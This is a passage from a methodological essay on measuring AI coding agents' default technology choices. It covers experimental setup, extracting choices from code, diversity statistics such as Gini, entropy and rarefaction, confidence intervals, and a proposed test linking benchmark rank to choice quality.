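Researchers should test several wordings of each project description and, separately, several sets of requirements. For example, an invoicing app could serve one freelancer, serve 500 people working at once, or run on a laptop with no internet connection. The agent's default is weak if its choice changes when only the wording changes, but a choice that changes with the requirements may show good judgement, so researchers shouldn't pool the two kinds of variation.

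### Running the agent

Every run should start in a new session from the same files, preferably in a fresh container, so that packages left over from one run can't influence the next. The number of repeats needed depends on how consistently the model chooses the same tool. In Ong and Vikati's February study, three runs of the same prompt gave the same tool in 93% of cases for package managers but in only 40% for real-time updates. A small pilot would show which categories justify the cost of extra runs.

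Test conditions that look identical may differ. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes two colleagues who run the same agent test with the same setup on different machines and get different scores. A report should therefore give the exact model version, the harness and its version, the system prompt, the permissions, whether the agent could search the web, and the date.

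Sampling settings belong on that list too. In Twist and colleagues' project tasks, the OpenAI and Anthropic models used a wider variety of libraries than the downloadable models. They also ran at a default temperature of 1.0, while the downloadable models ran at 0.6 or 0.7, so the higher temperature may explain some of the extra variety.

### Finding the technology in the code

The code is the best evidence of what an agent chose, but no single part of it is enough. Import statements list the libraries a program loads, and Twist and colleagues extracted them by pattern matching. Their results for the database project list "models" as a library that Llama 3.2 3B used in 96 of 100 responses. It almost certainly isn't a library, because Python programs import their own files with the same syntax, and database projects often keep table definitions in a file called `models.py`. With a complete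 project, a script can ignore any name that matches one of the project's files. It should also check whether the code uses a library after importing it, as the build-versus-buy protocol does.

Dependency files, such as `package.json` in JavaScript projects, list the packages and versions a project requires. Comparing the file before and after a run shows which packages the agent added and which the starter project already contained.

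Neither source reliably shows hosted services. Amplifying found that OpenAI's Dots published an app through ChatGPT Sites, and that choice of host may not appear in any import. Researchers also need to record web addresses, configuration files, the names of secret keys and where the finished app runs.

A language model can instead read the agent's transcript and name the tool. This is quick, and it picks up recommendations and reasons that the code doesn't contain. But the language model has to decide which tool was the main one. In Ong and Vikati's published example, a user asks for a database, and Claude Code recommends PostgreSQL with the Drizzle library and sets up Drizzle. The extracted tool is Drizzle, listed as a database library, and the example has no entry for PostgreSQL, the actual database. It seems better to take the choice from the code and use the transcript for the agent's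 questions and reasons.

With either method, people should label a random sample without seeing the automatic labels. Two members of Catal's team independently labelled 400 pieces of code and agreed on 373 (93%). The team settled the 27 disagreements, used the settled labels to improve its script, and then found that the script's labels matched theirs on 398 of the 400 pieces (99.5%). That result is probably a little optimistic because the team had adjusted the script to the same 400 pieces, so a new sample would be a fairer test.

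### Questions, custom code and multiple picks

Some responses contain no choice, for example because the agent asks a question instead. Leaving them out can make a default look stronger than it is. For feature flags in the February study, Claude Code wrote its own code in 69% of the 80 responses with an identifiable choice, but in 41% of all 135 responses.

Researchers should report both figures. If the model asks a question, they should count that as a separate outcome. They can then send a fixed reply that names no technology, as Schipper did, and record the model's next choice separately.

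Custom code should be one of the options, with written rules for borderline cases. The build-versus-buy protocol, for instance, counts library source code copied into the project as an outside library, because the library's makers can still supply updates. If an agent builds a login system on outside packages such as passlib, one entry should record that it used no login service and another should list the packages.

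When a response uses several products for the same job, dividing the credit between them keeps the total at 100%. Catal and colleagues did this, but Ong and Vikati gave each tool full credit in three categories. For hosting, their 112 responses produced 86 picks for Vercel (77%) and 32 for Railway (29%), which add up to more than 100%.

However, dividing the credit can make separate decisions look like indecision. An agent that puts an app's frontend on Vercel and its server on Railway has made two decisions, and the record should have a separate entry for each.

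Code whose technology a script can't identify needs its own label, because guessing would favour the well-known products that the script's rules cover best. In Catal and colleagues' data, 3.0% of single responses and 7.2% of the agents' files fell into this category.

### From counts to measures

Suppose two models each answer 100 requests for a Python web server. Model A uses Flask 80 times, FastAPI 15 times and Django 5 times. Model B uses Flask 15 times, FastAPI 80 times and Django 5 times.

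The simplest measure is the share of runs. If a model uses option *k* in *x*ₖ of *N* runs, its share is

$$p_k = \frac{x_k}{N}$$

Model A's share for Flask is 80%. Shares are easy to read, but there is one for every option, so researchers often want a single number for how concentrated the choices are. Zhang and colleagues used the Gini index:

$$G = \frac{1}{nN} \sum_{k=1}^{n} (2k - n - 1)\,x_k$$

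Here *n* is the number of options, *N* is again the number of runs, and the counts must be sorted from smallest to largest. Model A's counts are 5, 15 and 80, and their multipliers are −2, 0 and 2. The sum is −10 + 0 + 160 = 150, and dividing by 3 × 100 gives an index of 0.50. Model B has the same three counts, so its index is also 0.50, although it chose a different framework most often.

Zhang and colleagues give the maximum of the index as 1, but their formula can't reach it. A model that always picks the same option scores

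$$G_{\max} = \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is two thirds for three options and 0.80 for five. The index also rises when the list includes options that the model never uses. Zhang and colleagues counted every provider that appeared in any model's responses for a scenario, so adding a model with unusual tastes to the study could raise the scores of all the others.

Entropy avoids that problem:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

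Options with a share of zero add nothing to the sum. Entropy is 0 bits if a model always makes the same choice and log₂ *n* bits if it uses *n* options equally often, which is about 1.58 bits for three options. Model A's entropy is 0.88 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives 1.85, so its choices are slightly less varied than those of a model that divides its runs evenly between two frameworks.

The table shows what happens to model A's scores if the researcher adds frameworks that it never picks.

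| Frameworks on the list | Gini index | Highest possible Gini index | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.88 bits |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.88 bits |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 bits |

Dividing the Gini index by its maximum doesn't fully solve the problem, because model A's score would still rise from 0.75 with three frameworks to 0.94 with ten.

Entropy is also the same for both models, since it ignores which option is which. To compare what the models choose, a researcher needs the total variation distance *d* introduced earlier, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' shares for each option.

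For models A and B, the differences are 0.65 for Flask, 0.65 for FastAPI and 0 for Django, so *d* is 0.65. This means that 65 of model A's 100 runs would have to use a different framework for its shares to match model B's.

The distance is rarely zero, even between two batches of runs from the same model. Two batches of 100 runs from model A would differ by about 0.055 on average through chance alone, and two batches of ten runs by about 0.16. A distance of 0.15 between two models is therefore little evidence that their preferences differ if each made only ten runs.

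### How certain is a share?

If model A used Flask in 80 of 100 runs, its true rate might be somewhat higher or lower. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the rate:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{N}}$$

With an observed share *p̂* of 0.8, *N* = 100 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval runs from about 71% to 87%. It still works when all 100 runs agree, giving a range of 96% to 100%, while the simplest textbook formula gives a range of zero width.

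The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Running one prompt 100 times can show how often the model picks Flask for that prompt, but not how often it would pick Flask for web servers in general. Suppose the 100 runs consist of ten runs for each of ten projects, and model A uses Flask every time for eight projects and never for the other two. The share is still 80%, but there are effectively only ten observations, and the Wilson interval for eight out of ten is 49% to 94%.

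Most cases lie somewhere in between. If there are *m* runs per project, and *ρ* measures how alike the runs of one project are on a scale from 0 to 1, then *N* runs carry about as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With *ρ* at 0.5, ten runs for each of ten projects are worth about 18 independent runs, while two runs for each of 50 projects are worth about 67. New projects are usually a better use of the budget than further repeats.

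Researchers can calculate the interval by bootstrapping. They draw project descriptions at random from their set, allowing repeats and keeping all the runs of each description together, and recalculate the share. They repeat this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the resulting shares is the interval.

Published intervals are often narrower than this method would give. Ong and Vikati report an interval of 82.5% to 96% for Stripe's share of payment picks, but the 70 responses came from five wordings in only two projects. Catal and colleagues kept all responses to the same prompt together but treated the 12 prompts in each scenario as independent, so their intervals describe their 20 scenarios better than they describe new ones.

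### Counting distinct libraries

The number of distinct libraries a model uses grows with the number of runs, so a researcher can't compare the count from 100 runs with the count from ten. Rarefaction, a method that ecologists use to compare numbers of species, estimates how many distinct options a smaller sample would have contained:

$$E[S_m] = \sum_k \left[ 1 - \binom{N - x_k}{m} \Big/ \binom{N}{m} \right]$$

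The fraction is the chance that *m* runs, drawn at random from all *N*, include none of the *x*ₖ runs that used option *k*. In a random ten of model A's 100 runs, Flask is practically certain to appear, FastAPI has an 82% chance and Django a 42% chance. The expected number of frameworks is therefore about 2.2, compared with 3 in the full set. If another model has made only ten runs and used two frameworks, that is no evidence that it is less varied than model A.

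The same correction would remove one problem with comparing library counts from the 525 benchmark tasks and from Twist and Zhang's pull requests. A researcher would repeatedly draw samples of 525 whole pull requests rather than individual libraries, because libraries imported together aren't separate choices.

### A paired test of benchmark rank

Researchers could test whether benchmark results predict technology choices by extending the earlier idea of posing one job as both a closed and an open request. They would use many jobs and many models with known benchmark scores. One job might be to store invoices and list the overdue ones. For the closed task, automated tests run the program from outside, so it can use any language or database. For the open project, a client's message asks for a first version of such a tool. Both use the same harness, internet access and rules about outside packages.

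Testing 45 models on 60 jobs, with two forms of each job and five runs of each form, would take 27,000 runs. That is a lot, but Armature collected 16,893 sessions for its study.

The researchers would record whether the code passed each closed task and, separately, which technologies it used. *Precedent or Intent?* also separates these outcomes, because a passing test doesn't show which option the agent took. For the open projects, the researchers would record which technologies the model chose and how well they suited the project.

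Each model's rank should come from benchmarks separate from the closed tasks, because a poor technology choice could lower the pass rate on those tasks. It should also come from more than one benchmark, because a link between rank and technology choice that appears with only one ranking might be a product of that ranking's flaws. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that flaws in tasks or scoring can make an agent's measured performance wrong by up to 100% in relative terms. One benchmark it examined, τ-bench, counted empty responses as successes.

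People would have to judge whether a technology suits the project, at least where the requirements set no numerical target to test, because tests can miss a lot. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined agents' work on 18 real tasks and found that the code often functioned correctly but was not easy to use as it stood. The problems were in test coverage, formatting and general code quality, not in the choice of technology, and the agents date from early 2025.

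The judges should not know which model made a choice, how it ranks or whether its program passed. Showing them the code could reveal the model, since some models have a recognisable style. A short card listing the requirements and the technologies ("Python, Flask, SQLite, own login code") would be safer. Two people should rate each card independently, using criteria for suitability that the researchers published before the first run.

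| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The distance between two models' choices on open projects grows with the gap between their scores | Rank helps predict how much models' choices differ |
| Suitability ratings rise with benchmark score | Higher-ranked models choose better |
| A model's choices on closed tasks are about as close to its choices on open projects as two batches of open runs are to each other | Its benchmark code predicts its choices on new projects |
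| A model's choices on closed tasks are no closer to its own open choices than other models' are | Its benchmark code reveals, at most, a default that many models share |

To test the link between distances and score gaps, the researchers should repeatedly shuffle the scores among the models and count how often chance produces a link at least as strong. The usual significance test would overstate the evidence for a link because each model appears in many pairs.

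A non-significant result would not refute a link between score and suitability. With 20 models, the rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate correlation. To refute a link, the researchers would first have to specify the weakest correlation that would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. If the observed correlation were zero, ruling out anything stronger than 0.3 in either direction would take roughly 45 models, and more if many of them came from the same few companies.

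### What a leaderboard could publish

A leaderboard already runs each model many times under fixed conditions, so adding a set of open projects would be fairly cheap. An entry might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Pass rate | 74% |
| Most common Python web framework | Flask, 80% of runs (69–88%) |
| Own code instead of a login service | 45% of runs |
| Asked a question before choosing | 12% of runs |
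| Choice failed a stated requirement | 6% of runs |
| Basis | 50 projects, two runs each |
| Conditions | Model version, harness version, web access, date |

Only a higher pass rate and a lower share of failed requirements clearly make one model better than another. The other figures are descriptive. Ranking models by entropy would be a mistake, because a model that picked its framework at random would come out near the top.

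Another column could show how well the model writes code with its default choice and with the main alternatives. This might be more useful than the share itself to a user deciding whether to overrule the default. The comparison of 170 Python libraries by Zhang and colleagues suggests how much testing this would take. They ran each prompt five times on each of six models and collected 25,500 responses.

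The leaderboard should also publish the finished projects, so that others can recount the choices under different rules. But it should keep some of the project descriptions private, because model developers could otherwise train on them, and companies that sell developer tools could write web pages tailored to them.
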